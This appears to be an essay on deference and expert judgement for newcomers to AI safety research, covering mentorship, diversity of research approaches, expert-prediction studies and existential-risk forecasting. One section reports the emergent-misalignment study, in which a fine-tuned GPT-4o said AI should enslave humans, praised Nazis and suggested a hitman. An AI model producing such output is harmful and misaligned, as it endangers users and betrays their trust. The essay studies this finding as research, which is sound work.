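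A student can easily guard against losing sight of her own aims by writing down, before she starts, what she wants to find out and why the adviser's problem might help. If she has changed her mind three years later, she can reread the note and check whether she found a reason to change it or just stopped thinking about the question.

Shah's career advice seems at first to contradict what he told Shevlane's readers. In Shah's *FAQ* (2021), Bob wants to enter the field and asks Alice, an expert he trusts, what is most valuable to work on. She says it is probably robustness, which is how well neural networks cope with unusual or hostile inputs. Shah tells Bob to work out for himself how a solution would reduce the risk from AI. If Bob concludes that another topic is more valuable, such as impact regularization (penalizing an AI system for side effects), he should choose that topic. Alice may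 be right that robustness is more valuable, but it probably isn't 50 times more valuable, and Bob is likely to do much better work on a problem whose purpose he understands.

When a reader asked about the conflict, Shah explained that Alice gives Bob about five minutes, whereas Shevlane's advisers spend hours on a student's project. He would not recommend taking an idea from a senior person and working on it alone. An adviser's choice of problem is therefore worth following mainly because of the help that comes with it. Someone who looks at results every week can tell a student that her baseline is too weak, or that an earlier group tried the same thing. A famous researcher's list of important open problems doesn't come with that help. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* similarly says that people without a mentor are welcome to try, but should choose research with fast feedback so that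 they can find their mistakes through experiments if nobody else points them out.

### Learning a mentor's reasons

Programmes that train AI safety researchers have had to decide how much deference to encourage. The organizers of MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, describe two ways a field can go wrong. If nobody learns how the experts think, the field fills with naive, overconfident opinions, and beginners all make the same basic mistakes. If everyone adopts a mentor's views wholesale, nobody questions the existing approaches. MATS addresses the first problem by selecting people partly for their ability to absorb a mentor's way of thinking and generally turning away applicants without a mentor. It then tries to get participants to examine their assumptions and argue with their peers.

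One person who discussed this policy with the organizers thought the worry about deference was overdone. Beginners who don't learn from experienced people often rely on other beginners, so discouraging deference to mentors may just lead them to defer to people who know less. The field was also short of mentors and needed some willing to teach without feeling guilty about it.

What a newcomer absorbs depends on her mentor. Shah now heads AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, writes that most people in AI safety think AI systems will probably end up with goals catastrophically different from ours unless people make a massive effort to prevent it. Shah sees no particularly compelling argument that this would happen by default. If one newcomer deferred to Shah for three years and another to a more typical colleague, both could become good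 researchers but hold opposite beliefs about why their work matters, so neither should treat those beliefs as a finding of the field.

Many programmes now settle the choice of problem early. In 2025 the Pivotal Research Fellowship picked its mentors and their research directions first, and most applicants then applied to the mentors they wanted. This gave fellows well-defined projects from the first day, but they had to choose between research directions when they knew least about them.

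In a 2026 post, a researcher described one-to-one conversations with about 75 fellows from Pivotal and four similar programmes. The researcher thought a large fraction of them couldn't explain step by step how AI might cause a catastrophe, predict what a leading researcher would say about a new question, or write out their own reasons for worrying and notice where they were relying on someone else. The researcher blamed the way fellowships work more than the fellows. Fellowships last 8 to 12 weeks, mentors want help with their own research, employers want to see a finished paper, and fellows at an elite programme on AI risk find it embarrassing to admit that they don't know why AI is risky.

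This evidence is informal. The conversations were career chats and feedback sessions, not tests, and most of the fellows worked on governance. The author admits to fitting the description and perhaps projecting it onto others. The post also doesn't compare the fellows with people who learned the subject without a mentor, who might have done no better. The author partly accepts the objection that people often come to understand a field by doing research in it, so a fellow who is confused in week ten may be on the right path. A chemist can do useful work without being able to say why chemistry matters, because other chemists have already worked out which questions are worth asking. The author argues that AI safety researchers haven't done this yet, so someone who can't connect her project to the danger can't tell whether it is useful.

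In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris recommends writing out the argument for a belief and marking every step taken on trust. He compares this to Lean, a program for checking proofs. A mathematician who wants to test the overall structure of a proof in Lean can type "sorry" in place of any step she hasn't proved yet, and the program will accept that step and check the rest. Similarly, a researcher who writes "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so" can go on believing it, but she now knows what kind of news should change her mind.

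For example, one reader of the 2026 post argued that if people build something that is smarter than any human, pursues goals, learns from experience and is easy to copy, they will lose control of their future. This assumes that nobody can control something much smarter than themselves. Other readers attacked that step, saying that a system with the right goals would do what people asked. The argument takes a minute to learn and sounds complete, so a fellow who had memorized it might not notice the assumption. If she had marked the assumption as unproved with a "sorry", she would know which literature to read next.

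A short argument about superintelligence once persuaded Shlegeris immediately that technical safety research was useful. Years later, he saw that it relied on unstated assumptions, including that researchers could make progress before they knew what kind of technology advanced AI would use. He still accepted the conclusion, and thought his only mistake was not noticing that the argument was a sketch rather than a proof. He also warns against taking the comparison with proofs too far, because beliefs about the world usually rest on many small arguments, so losing one should change a conclusion only a little.

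Marking a step as taken on trust doesn't show whether the trusted person is right about it. Shlegeris wrote that people generally have better opinions the longer they have been in effective altruism, the movement to which much of the early AI safety community belonged. Ngo objected in the comments that where the whole movement is wrong, longer-standing members will have worse opinions and nobody inside will notice. A newcomer whose "sorrys" all point to people in the same circle should therefore check at least one of them with someone outside it.

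### Working on an idea one thinks less likely

Even if an adviser's judgement is perfect, it doesn't follow that every student should work on the approach he thinks most likely to succeed. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that if scientists all have the same evidence and each picks the most promising method, they will all pick the same one, and the community may do worse than if some had tried another.

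Suppose there are two approaches to a problem and at most one of them is sound. Approach A is sound with probability 0.6 and approach B with probability 0.3, which leaves a 0.1 chance that neither is. Anyone who works on a sound approach has a 20% chance of solving the problem, independently of the others, and work on an unsound one always fails. If ten people work on A, their chance of at least one success is

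0.6 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.54

With seven on A and three on B, it is

0.6 × (1 − 0.8⁷) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.8³) ≈ 0.62

The group's chance of success is highest with seven people on A and three on B, even if all ten agree that A is twice as likely to be sound. The first person on B raises that chance by 6 percentage points. The tenth person on A raises it by only 1.6 points, because if A is sound, one of the other nine will probably solve the problem anyway.

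The advice depends on how many people are already working and on how unlikely B is. With these numbers, the first four should choose A, and the fifth is the first who would do more good on B. If B's probability were below about 8%, all ten should work on A. So a student who wants to justify an unpopular topic needs some idea of how many capable people are already working on the popular one, which her adviser probably knows better than she does.

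She also needs a reasonable chance of doing the work well. The example gives everyone the same 20% chance of success on a sound approach, but a beginner who leaves her adviser's approach may lose his supervision too. If that lowers her chance to 5%, she adds only 1.5 points as the first person on B, slightly less than she would as the tenth person on A. Shah's case for supervision and Kitcher's case for variety both apply here, so a student does the most for the field by finding someone who will supervise her work on B. An adviser who believes in A could also let one of his ten students try B and keep reading her drafts.

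Kitcher thought ambition could help spread people out. Suppose only the first person to solve the problem gets credit. If ten people work on A, each has a 5.4% chance of getting it, while someone who moves to B alone has a 6% chance, so a selfish researcher would move. After that, nobody else gains by moving, so the group stays at nine on A and one on B, with a 58% chance of success. Ambition helps in this example but doesn't produce the best division. A student also has a selfish reason to stay on A if their next job depends on a letter from an adviser who thinks B is hopeless.

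Someone who works on B for these reasons doesn't have to believe it. She needs only what the philosopher Will Fleisher calls endorsement, a commitment to developing and defending a theory in her research without necessarily thinking it true. This commitment has to be fairly stable, because a researcher who switched approaches after every discouraging result would finish little. Endorsement allows her to accept her adviser's probabilities and still decline his choice of problem. But other people may mistake her commitment for an opinion. If three researchers argue for B in print, a newcomer may count three experts who believe in it when all three would give it a 30% chance of being right. The researchers can prevent this by stating that probability in their papers.

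Funders also consider what others already support. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a grant to an organization that mostly backs speculative basic research in AI safety. Some of that research was unlikely to succeed, but it might prove critical in bad scenarios that the funder thought relatively unlikely. The funder preferred MATS's mix of projects overall, but MATS and the AI companies were already supporting such projects, which was a reason to put the next grant into something different.

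### Would researchers do better to talk less?

If agreement can come too early, a community might benefit from limiting communication among its members. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found support for this idea in computer models he published in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the models and tests how far the result holds.

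In the 2007 model, a group of doctors has an old drug that works half the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, though for all the doctors know, the new drug's figure could be 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better. In every round she gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she favours, then uses Bayes' rule to update her belief based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.

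The difference between the drugs is so small that luck often hides it. About 46% of the time, a trial of 1,000 patients on the new drug will produce fewer than 500 successes, which wrongly suggests that the old drug is better. If every doctor sees every result, an unlucky run can persuade all of them to go back to the old drug. Nobody then tests the new one, so the group never discovers its mistake. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and each sees only her own results and her two neighbours', misleading results spread more slowly, and someone is likely to keep testing the new drug until the data show that it is better. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but more often agreed on the better drug.

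Rosenstock and colleagues ran the simulation at least 10,000 times for each of many settings and found that the benefit of fewer connections mostly disappears when the problem gets easier. With ten doctors and a new drug that works 51% of the time, the ring's advantage is less than two percentage points. The advantage is zero when the drug works 52.5% of the time, where only about 5% of batches of 1,000 patients make it look worse than the old one. Larger groups also benefit less from having fewer connections. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group gets the right answer 99.12% of the time and needs 20 rounds on average, while the ring is right every time but needs 1,977 rounds. Fewer connections help noticeably only when the group is small, each batch of data is small and the options are nearly equally good.

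In their 2016 preprint, the same three researchers called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation", a phrase missing from the abstract of the published version. The published paper is more careful about real communities. Nobody knows which communities resemble which model, and some experimental evidence supports Zollman. In one study, people searching for high payoffs seemed to do better in less connected groups when the search was hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* places Zollman's model in a tradition of abstract, highly idealized models, so its percentages aren't forecasts for any actual field.

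AI safety looks more like the difficult cases than the easy ones, since good data are scarce and it is hard to tell which approaches are better. But restricting the sharing of results would leave each researcher with even less data. Rosenstock and colleagues point to better remedies. Some researchers can stubbornly keep testing the less promising option while everyone still shares all the data, or the community can demand more data before it drops an idea. They also note that in all the models they discuss, a group needs to keep a variety of beliefs for a while, as Zollman found. For example, if three people worked on approach B and published their results, B would stay under test and everyone could still see the data.

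The doctors in these models share results but never adopt a colleague's opinion because of who the colleague is. The models therefore leave out the adviser who tells ten students, without offering data, that B is hopeless.

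## Can experienced researchers tell which ideas will work?

An adviser who tells ten students that approach B is hopeless is making a prediction. If he has watched many similar approaches fail, his prediction may be worth trusting even without data. Researchers have tested such predictions by describing an experiment to experts and asking them to predict the result. Most of these tests come from outside AI safety, and none of them covers what safety researchers most want to know, which is whether a method will still work on systems far more capable than today's.

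### Choosing between two published ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of this question in AI research. The researchers collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, gave specialists a summary of each idea without its results, and asked which had performed better. A pair might be two ways of tricking a chatbot into answering requests it is supposed to refuse, where the better one succeeds more often. Both results in a pair came from the same paper, so the conditions were comparable. The winner was the idea that did better on most of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests), and the researchers dropped pairs with fewer than three.

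The 25 specialists worked on language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Wen and colleagues assigned five of them to each of five topics, and about two-thirds had published on their topic. They had written between 2 and 90 papers each, with an average of 19. They spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about as accurate as guessing at random.

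A sample of 45 pairs leaves a lot of room for luck. If the vote is right with probability p, the standard error, which is the typical gap between measured and true accuracy, is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ 45)

This comes to about 7.5 percentage points when p is near one half, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 63% for the vote's true accuracy. Such a panel could be somewhat better than chance, but it is very unlikely to be right three times in four. Voting should also have improved accuracy. If each specialist had been right 60% of the time and their mistakes had been unrelated, the majority would have been right about 68% of the time. That is above the interval, so the individual specialists were probably not much better than chance.

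In a choice between two ideas, a verdict that is right with probability p has a likelihood ratio of p ÷ (1 − p). For this panel the ratio is about 1, which means its verdicts provide no evidence, and at the top of the interval it is 1.7. So 1.5 was not an unfairly low ratio for the imaginary safety researcher's rejection of an idea.

Wen and colleagues also report that the best specialist on each topic was right 60.0% of the time. But they picked these five people by their scores on the same 45 pairs, so the selection was partly due to luck. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five people tossing coins would be right about 69% of the time on average, so the 60% is no evidence that anyone on the panel had a talent for the task. To find such a person, researchers would have to pick the top scorers on one set of pairs and test them on another.

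The specialists did not agree much either. On average they sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, but because each person's own vote counts toward the majority, five people voting by coin toss would do so about 69% of the time. The few leanings the specialists shared were wrong about as often as they were right.

An AI system scored higher than the specialists on the same 45 pairs, with 29 right answers (64.4%) to their 22, but a gap of seven on so few pairs could be luck. The system was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which Wen and colleagues had fine-tuned (trained further) on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and combined with a program that searched older papers. It was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs, where GPT-4.1 had performed at chance before fine-tuning. The result on this much larger set shows that the summaries contained usable clues to the outcome, though some of those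 clues may have had little to do with the quality of the ideas. Wen and colleagues checked for several shortcuts, such as favouring longer descriptions, but could not rule them all out.

If the clues were there, the specialists may have failed to learn them because they had seen too few results. Kahneman and Klein say intuition requires many cases with a clear answer to each, and the fine-tuned model had far more of these than a researcher gets. Participants in another study, whose ideas Wen and colleagues also used to test their system, spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. Someone working full time at that pace would see about 20 results a year and need some 300 years to see 6,000. Researchers can also learn from other people's papers, but many failed ideas never become papers.

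Experience may still help researchers judge ideas, despite these results. Wen and colleagues call the 45 pairs a challenging subset, and their own system did worse on them than on the full set. They do not report whether the person with 90 papers did better than the person with two. Most importantly, researchers had already thought each idea worth carrying out and publishing, so the test included few ideas with obvious flaws. A football scout may be unable to say which of two professionals will score more goals next season, but still see within a minute that a beginner can't play. Shah was making this easier kind of judgment when he said that more than 95% of new PhD students have bad ideas.

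### A result that surprised the field

In February 2025 a group of safety researchers announced the results of fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with a program that contains a security hole and doesn't mention it. They expected the model to write insecure code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that its answers also included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and advice to a user who was fed up with her husband to consider a hitman. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model gave answers like these 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The group called the effect emergent misalignment.

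Before publishing, the group surveyed AI researchers, including safety researchers, who did not know the result. The respondents rated how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible findings, which included the real ones. They rated the real ones as highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Owain Evans, who supervised the project, told the podcast AXRP that people "really did not predict this kind of thing". On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he called the exercise "a little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. Yudkowsky, who thought the result might be good news, wrote that he would not have predicted it either.

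A great strength of the survey was that the group ran it in advance. After the paper came out, a number of people online called the result obvious, and without the survey nobody could have shown that researchers had thought otherwise.

Still, being surprised by a result is weaker evidence of poor judgement than doing badly on a scored forecast. Suppose a researcher gives each of 100 odd results a 5% chance, and five of them happen. Her probabilities were exactly right, but she will look like a terrible forecaster if people ask her only about those five. The group ran its survey because it already had a startling result, and researchers with dull results seldom survey anyone. In a fair test, the organizers would choose the questions without regard to the answers, collect a probability for each and score all of them. A rating of "highly surprising" could also come from a researcher who gave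 the result a 10% chance or from one who gave it one in a million, although the second made a much worse mistake.

The survey doesn't favour junior researchers over senior ones either. By Evans's accounts, nearly everyone was surprised, and he was sceptical himself. Jan Betley, the paper's first author, had noticed that models trained on insecure code rated themselves low on alignment, so he began asking them unrelated questions. Evans said on AXRP that he had wondered whether the training had broken the model and it was giving random answers, some of them nasty. The group therefore trained other models for comparison. A model trained on the same requests with secure code hardly misbehaved, and a model whose users had asked for insecure code, for example for a security class, mostly didn't either. Evans's experience didn't help him foresee the effect, but his doubt was reasonable, and the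 comparisons that resolved it are a large part of why other people believed the result.

Betley and colleagues take researchers' widespread surprise at the result as a sign of how far the field is from a mature science of alignment. Evans adds that the effect wasn't hard to find, and that OpenAI could in principle have found it in GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out. If a student had proposed the experiment in 2023, most senior researchers would probably have told her to expect only bad code, and she would have learned very little from their agreement. Because the experiment was so easy, she would have done better to run it than to ask around.

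### Rank, citations and accuracy

Testing whether seniority itself helps requires asking senior and junior people the same questions and scoring their answers. DellaVigna and Pope (2016) did this in economics in *Predicting Experimental Results*. Nearly 10,000 people, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. They were split into 18 groups, each with a different reason to try hard, such as a bonus for every 100 points or money for charity. DellaVigna and Pope told 208 academics how three of the groups had done and asked them to forecast the average score of each of the other 15. They did not look at those 15 results until the academics had answered, so they could not have chosen questions to make anyone look bad.

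A typical academic's forecasts missed the true scores by 169 points, or about 8%. The average of all 208 forecasts missed by 93 points and beat 96% of the individual forecasters. Most of the gain came from the first few forecasts. The average of five academics' forecasts missed by 114 points, and the average of 20 missed by 99.

Applying the earlier formula for overlapping opinions to these figures gives an estimate of how strongly the academics' errors were correlated. If the typical error shrinks with the square root of the variance, a correlation of 0.3 fits well, giving errors of 112 points for five people, 98 for 20 and 93 for all 208. By this estimate, the 208 academics together provided only as much information as about 3.3 independent ones, and a student who asks five people instead of one gets most of the available benefit.

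Higher-ranked academics did not forecast more accurately. Full professors were, if anything, slightly less accurate than assistant professors, and the least-cited third of the academics did best. When DellaVigna and Pope considered rank, citations and field together, none of them made a statistically significant difference, so the data don't show that eminence makes people worse. But the 147 PhD students who made the same forecasts were at least as accurate as the academics. Having written a paper on a question's subject didn't help either, and the data rule out an advantage of more than about 8 points. Eminent academics did not seem to rush the survey, as they might have done because their time is valuable.

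When DellaVigna and Pope asked the academics how well various groups would do, the academics predicted that highly cited researchers would be more accurate and PhD students less. A newcomer who asked these economists whose forecasts to trust would have got a confident but mistaken answer.

A short track record was more useful. People who were more accurate on one simple question about payment also tended to be more accurate on the others. An academic who was 100 points more accurate on that question was about 9 points more accurate on the rest, compared with about 30 points for the non-academic groups. DellaVigna and Pope combined such a score with measures of effort and confidence to pick out the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students. These students beat the academics by 15% on questions not used to select them. This supports Goldman's view that a track record may be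 the best evidence a novice can get. Wen and colleagues did not test their best specialists on separate questions in this way.

The academics forecast the scores more accurately than people with no training in economics. Undergraduates were somewhat worse, business students worse again and online workers much worse, largely because many of them guessed too low across the board. But all these samples did about equally well when DellaVigna and Pope scored them only on putting the 15 groups in the right order, which is the kind of judgment an adviser makes when helping a student choose between projects. After averaging, the online workers' ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true order, compared with 0.83 for the academics'.

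In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) report a similar comparison from Germany. They asked members of the public whether the government should spend more on schools. One group got no information, another learned how much the government already spent per pupil, and a third could click on a link to find out. Then 127 economics professors and a separate sample of about 1,000 adults estimated how many people in each group had wanted more spending.

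| Group | Actual share | Professors' average forecast | Public's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| Learned current spending | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Could look it up | 72% | 53% | 40% |

The professors' average predictions were off by about 14 percentage points and the public's by about 27. The professors also correctly predicted that telling people the figure would reduce support more than offering them a link, while the public predicted the opposite by a small margin. But the public was closer on the effect of the link, which lowered support by 5 points. The public's answers imply a fall of 7 points, and the professors' imply a fall of 12.

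Professors who had worked on the economics of education did no better than the rest. This comparison is weak because only about 8% of the professors, or roughly ten people, had published in that area. But it agrees with DellaVigna and Pope's finding about people who had written on the subject of a question. In both studies, general training in economics helped people estimate how large a number would be, and specializing in the topic added no detectable benefit.

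Neither study is about AI safety, where experience could matter either more or less. Economics PhD students have already spent years learning the same core material as their professors, so seniority may add little. A newcomer to AI safety may have read about the subject for only a few months, and an experienced colleague could easily know much more that matters. On the other hand, economists have run many experiments on how people respond to pay and information. If long exposure to those results doesn't make full professors better forecasters than assistant professors, it is hard to see why a long career in AI safety would improve forecasts on questions that no experiment has settled.

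Senior people may be better at predicting what their own colleagues will value. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to read short descriptions of research questions in management and say which of four tiers of journal had published each paper. Excluding ties, their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual editors barely agreed with one another, and Gong and colleagues cite earlier research in which neither career stage nor editorial experience made reviewers more consistent. The editors' limited knowledge of which ideas reach the best journals is useful to a student who needs a job, but a paper in a leading journal can still be wrong.

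### Judging ideas with experiments to go on

All these studies asked participants to judge from a written description. But researchers at work run an experiment, look at the result and decide what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill in October 2026 in *TasteVal*. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and their benchmark covers the last two.

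Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They assigned each of eight problems in AI development, such as choosing data for training a model, to at least two experts, and paid every expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before starting. The experts described an experiment in words rather than writing code, an AI system carried it out and reported back, and the experts chose the next one. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end AI chip.

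Twenty AI models then attempted the same problems under the same limits. To compare two attempts, Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower final score and measure how much computing each attempt needed to reach it. If an expert used 40 hours of computing to reach that score and a model used 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 against the best human attempt on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

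The experts were still better at telling whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The experts usually changed one thing at a time and gave up on failing ideas partway through, whereas Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment and seldom stopped early. Neither the experts nor the models were very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system sort the final submissions by novelty. It classed most of the experts' entries as combinations of published methods and found no wholly new component in any of the models' work.

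TasteVal shows that research taste is at least partly measurable, and that some people and systems get much more out of the same budget than others. It doesn't show whether senior researchers have better taste, because Jaffe and Sherburn keep only the best human attempt on each problem and don't compare experts by level of experience. The same set-up could test this. If 20 advisers and 20 first-year students attempted the same problems and the advisers typically needed half as much computing, a student could estimate how much computing they would save by following an adviser's choice of experiments.

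Such an estimate would hold only for problems with good feedback, which much of AI safety lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that a program can score accurately, usually in under ten minutes. On four of the tasks, they also hid the scoring rule from two of the models, which then had to invent their own measures of progress. The models' multipliers fell by half or a little more, although with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. The human experts did not try this version.

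### What experienced researchers know besides the answer

An adviser can be useful even if he can't predict results. Suppose a student has ten ideas, of which one would work. Six of the others have flaws an experienced person would recognize, because somebody has already tried them or because the planned comparison couldn't show what she wants to know. If she picks at random, she has a 10% chance of choosing the good one. If her adviser crosses out the six flawed ideas, her chance rises to 25%, even if he can only guess among the remaining four.

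Published ideas like those Wen and colleagues used have mostly been screened this way already. The problems Shah sees in first-year students' ideas, such as ignorance of existing work, are mostly ones an adviser can catch without predicting results. An adviser who says "a group tried that two years ago, and the effect vanished when they used a second dataset" is reporting a fact that the student can look up. An adviser who says which of two sound methods will score higher is attempting a prediction that the specialists could not make reliably.

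Experience is correlated with success in publishing. *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, a June 2026 study, measures experience by how much a team has published before.

*Specialisation and experience of research teams* finds in one comparison that more experienced teams were more than twice as likely to write a paper in the top 5% for impact, a gap of 4.3 percentage points. It also finds a weaker link for teams that specialize. Good judgement about which ideas will work could produce this pattern, but so could careful execution, more money or a well-known name. Teams whose early papers do well are also more likely to survive long enough to become experienced.

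Experts may also know which results they can predict. *SciPredict* (2026) asked specialists in the natural sciences to predict the outcomes of experiments, and they were right only about 20% of the time, roughly the same as leading AI models. But they were right about 80% of the time on questions they rated as feasible to answer without doing the experiment, and about 5% of the time on those they rated as infeasible. The AI models were much worse at judging which outcomes they could predict.

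A student can use this by asking a senior researcher whether anyone could know the answer without running the experiment, before asking for the answer. How sure the researcher sounds about the answer is a less dependable guide. The German professors who felt certain of their forecasts gave almost the same numbers as those who did not.

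## When the experts disagree: forecasts of catastrophe and of AI progress

Nobody can run an experiment to find out how likely AI is to kill everyone, so a newcomer has to rely on arguments and other people's estimates, which vary widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who puts it at practically zero.

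In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, gathered people with different claims to expertise on such questions and offered them money to persuade one another.

### A tournament about extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were specialists, mostly in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or existential risk in general. The other 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events up to about two years ahead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to agree on good estimates. The participants worked through 172 questions, some about the next two years and some about 2100.

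They did not come to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) and the discussion below it cover the main results. These are the median estimates for the period up to 2100, where a catastrophe means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years:

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
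| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI. But the specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war, so the ratios were similar. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. An AI specialist's 3% may therefore partly reflect how dangerous she thinks the world is in general, as well as what she knows about AI. The specialists on each danger may also know something that generalists miss.

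Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that in four months of discussion neither group materially changed the other's views. They would find this puzzling if the participants had been methodically weighing evidence, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe when no result is likely to embarrass them soon.

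Some participants blamed the format. They argued in comment threads with teammates they knew mostly by username. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and that by then he or she had forgotten the details. Another wished for calls where people could examine each other's assumptions.

The Forecasting Research Institute later worked with a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI, and asked them to look for events before 2030 that would most change their minds. It reports that the worried participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. These are odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832, so a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach the worried group's estimate. A single event before 2030 is unlikely to be that informative.

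A newcomer also has reason to doubt that the tournament's specialists were typical of their fields, since people who don't take human extinction seriously are unlikely to spend four months discussing it. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. By one commenter's reading of the report, 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

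The wording of such questions can greatly affect the answers. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than in percentages. An employee of the institute thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, because specialists already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could account for the whole gap between 3% and 0.38%.

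### Scoring the short-term questions

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. This table shows the probability each group had given to what AI systems actually achieved:

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
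|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the specialists had given these results a 24.6% probability and the superforecasters 9.7%. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so neither group had seen how quickly money and talent would move into language models.

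These figures favour the specialists' view of AI progress, but less than they seem to. Dividing the specialists' probability by the superforecasters' for each result gives likelihood ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Multiplying them gives about 65, but that would be the combined ratio only if the four results were independent. One surprise, the speed at which language models improved, largely explains all four, so the combined ratio is probably much closer to 4 than to 65.

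The specialists did worse on climate technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. The specialists also underestimated the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity by more than the superforecasters did. Over all 38 questions, the accuracy of the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

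Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much as averaging had helped DellaVigna and Pope's economists.

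None of this shows whose estimate of extinction risk is better. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most and least worried participants had also largely agreed about the next few years, and where their predictions matched, the results cannot favour either side's view of 2100.

Waiting until 2100 would barely help us judge which forecast was better. We could compare them only if humanity survived, and in that case someone who gave extinction from AI a 0.38% chance would have given 99.62% to what happened, while someone who gave it 3% would have given 97%. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, which is almost no evidence for the lower forecast.

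The specialists' better record on AI progress could still matter indirectly, depending on why people thought extinction unlikely. Imagine two people who both put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%. One thinks there is a 6% chance that AI will surpass people this century, and a 50% chance that it would kill everyone if it did. The other is sure that AI will surpass people but puts the chance that it would then kill everyone at 3%. Fast progress should push the first person's estimate up towards 50% and leave the second person's at 3%. One commenter on the tournament says the disagreement about AI risk mostly wasn't about when advanced AI will arrive. If so, most of the sceptics resemble the second person, and the surprises of 2025 gave them little reason to change their estimates.

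More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, exists. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The superforecasters put the chance of his saying so at 1%, and the specialists put it at 9%.

### Why AI researchers disagree

Severin Field surveyed researchers to find out what beliefs lie behind such disagreements. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only about 9% were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

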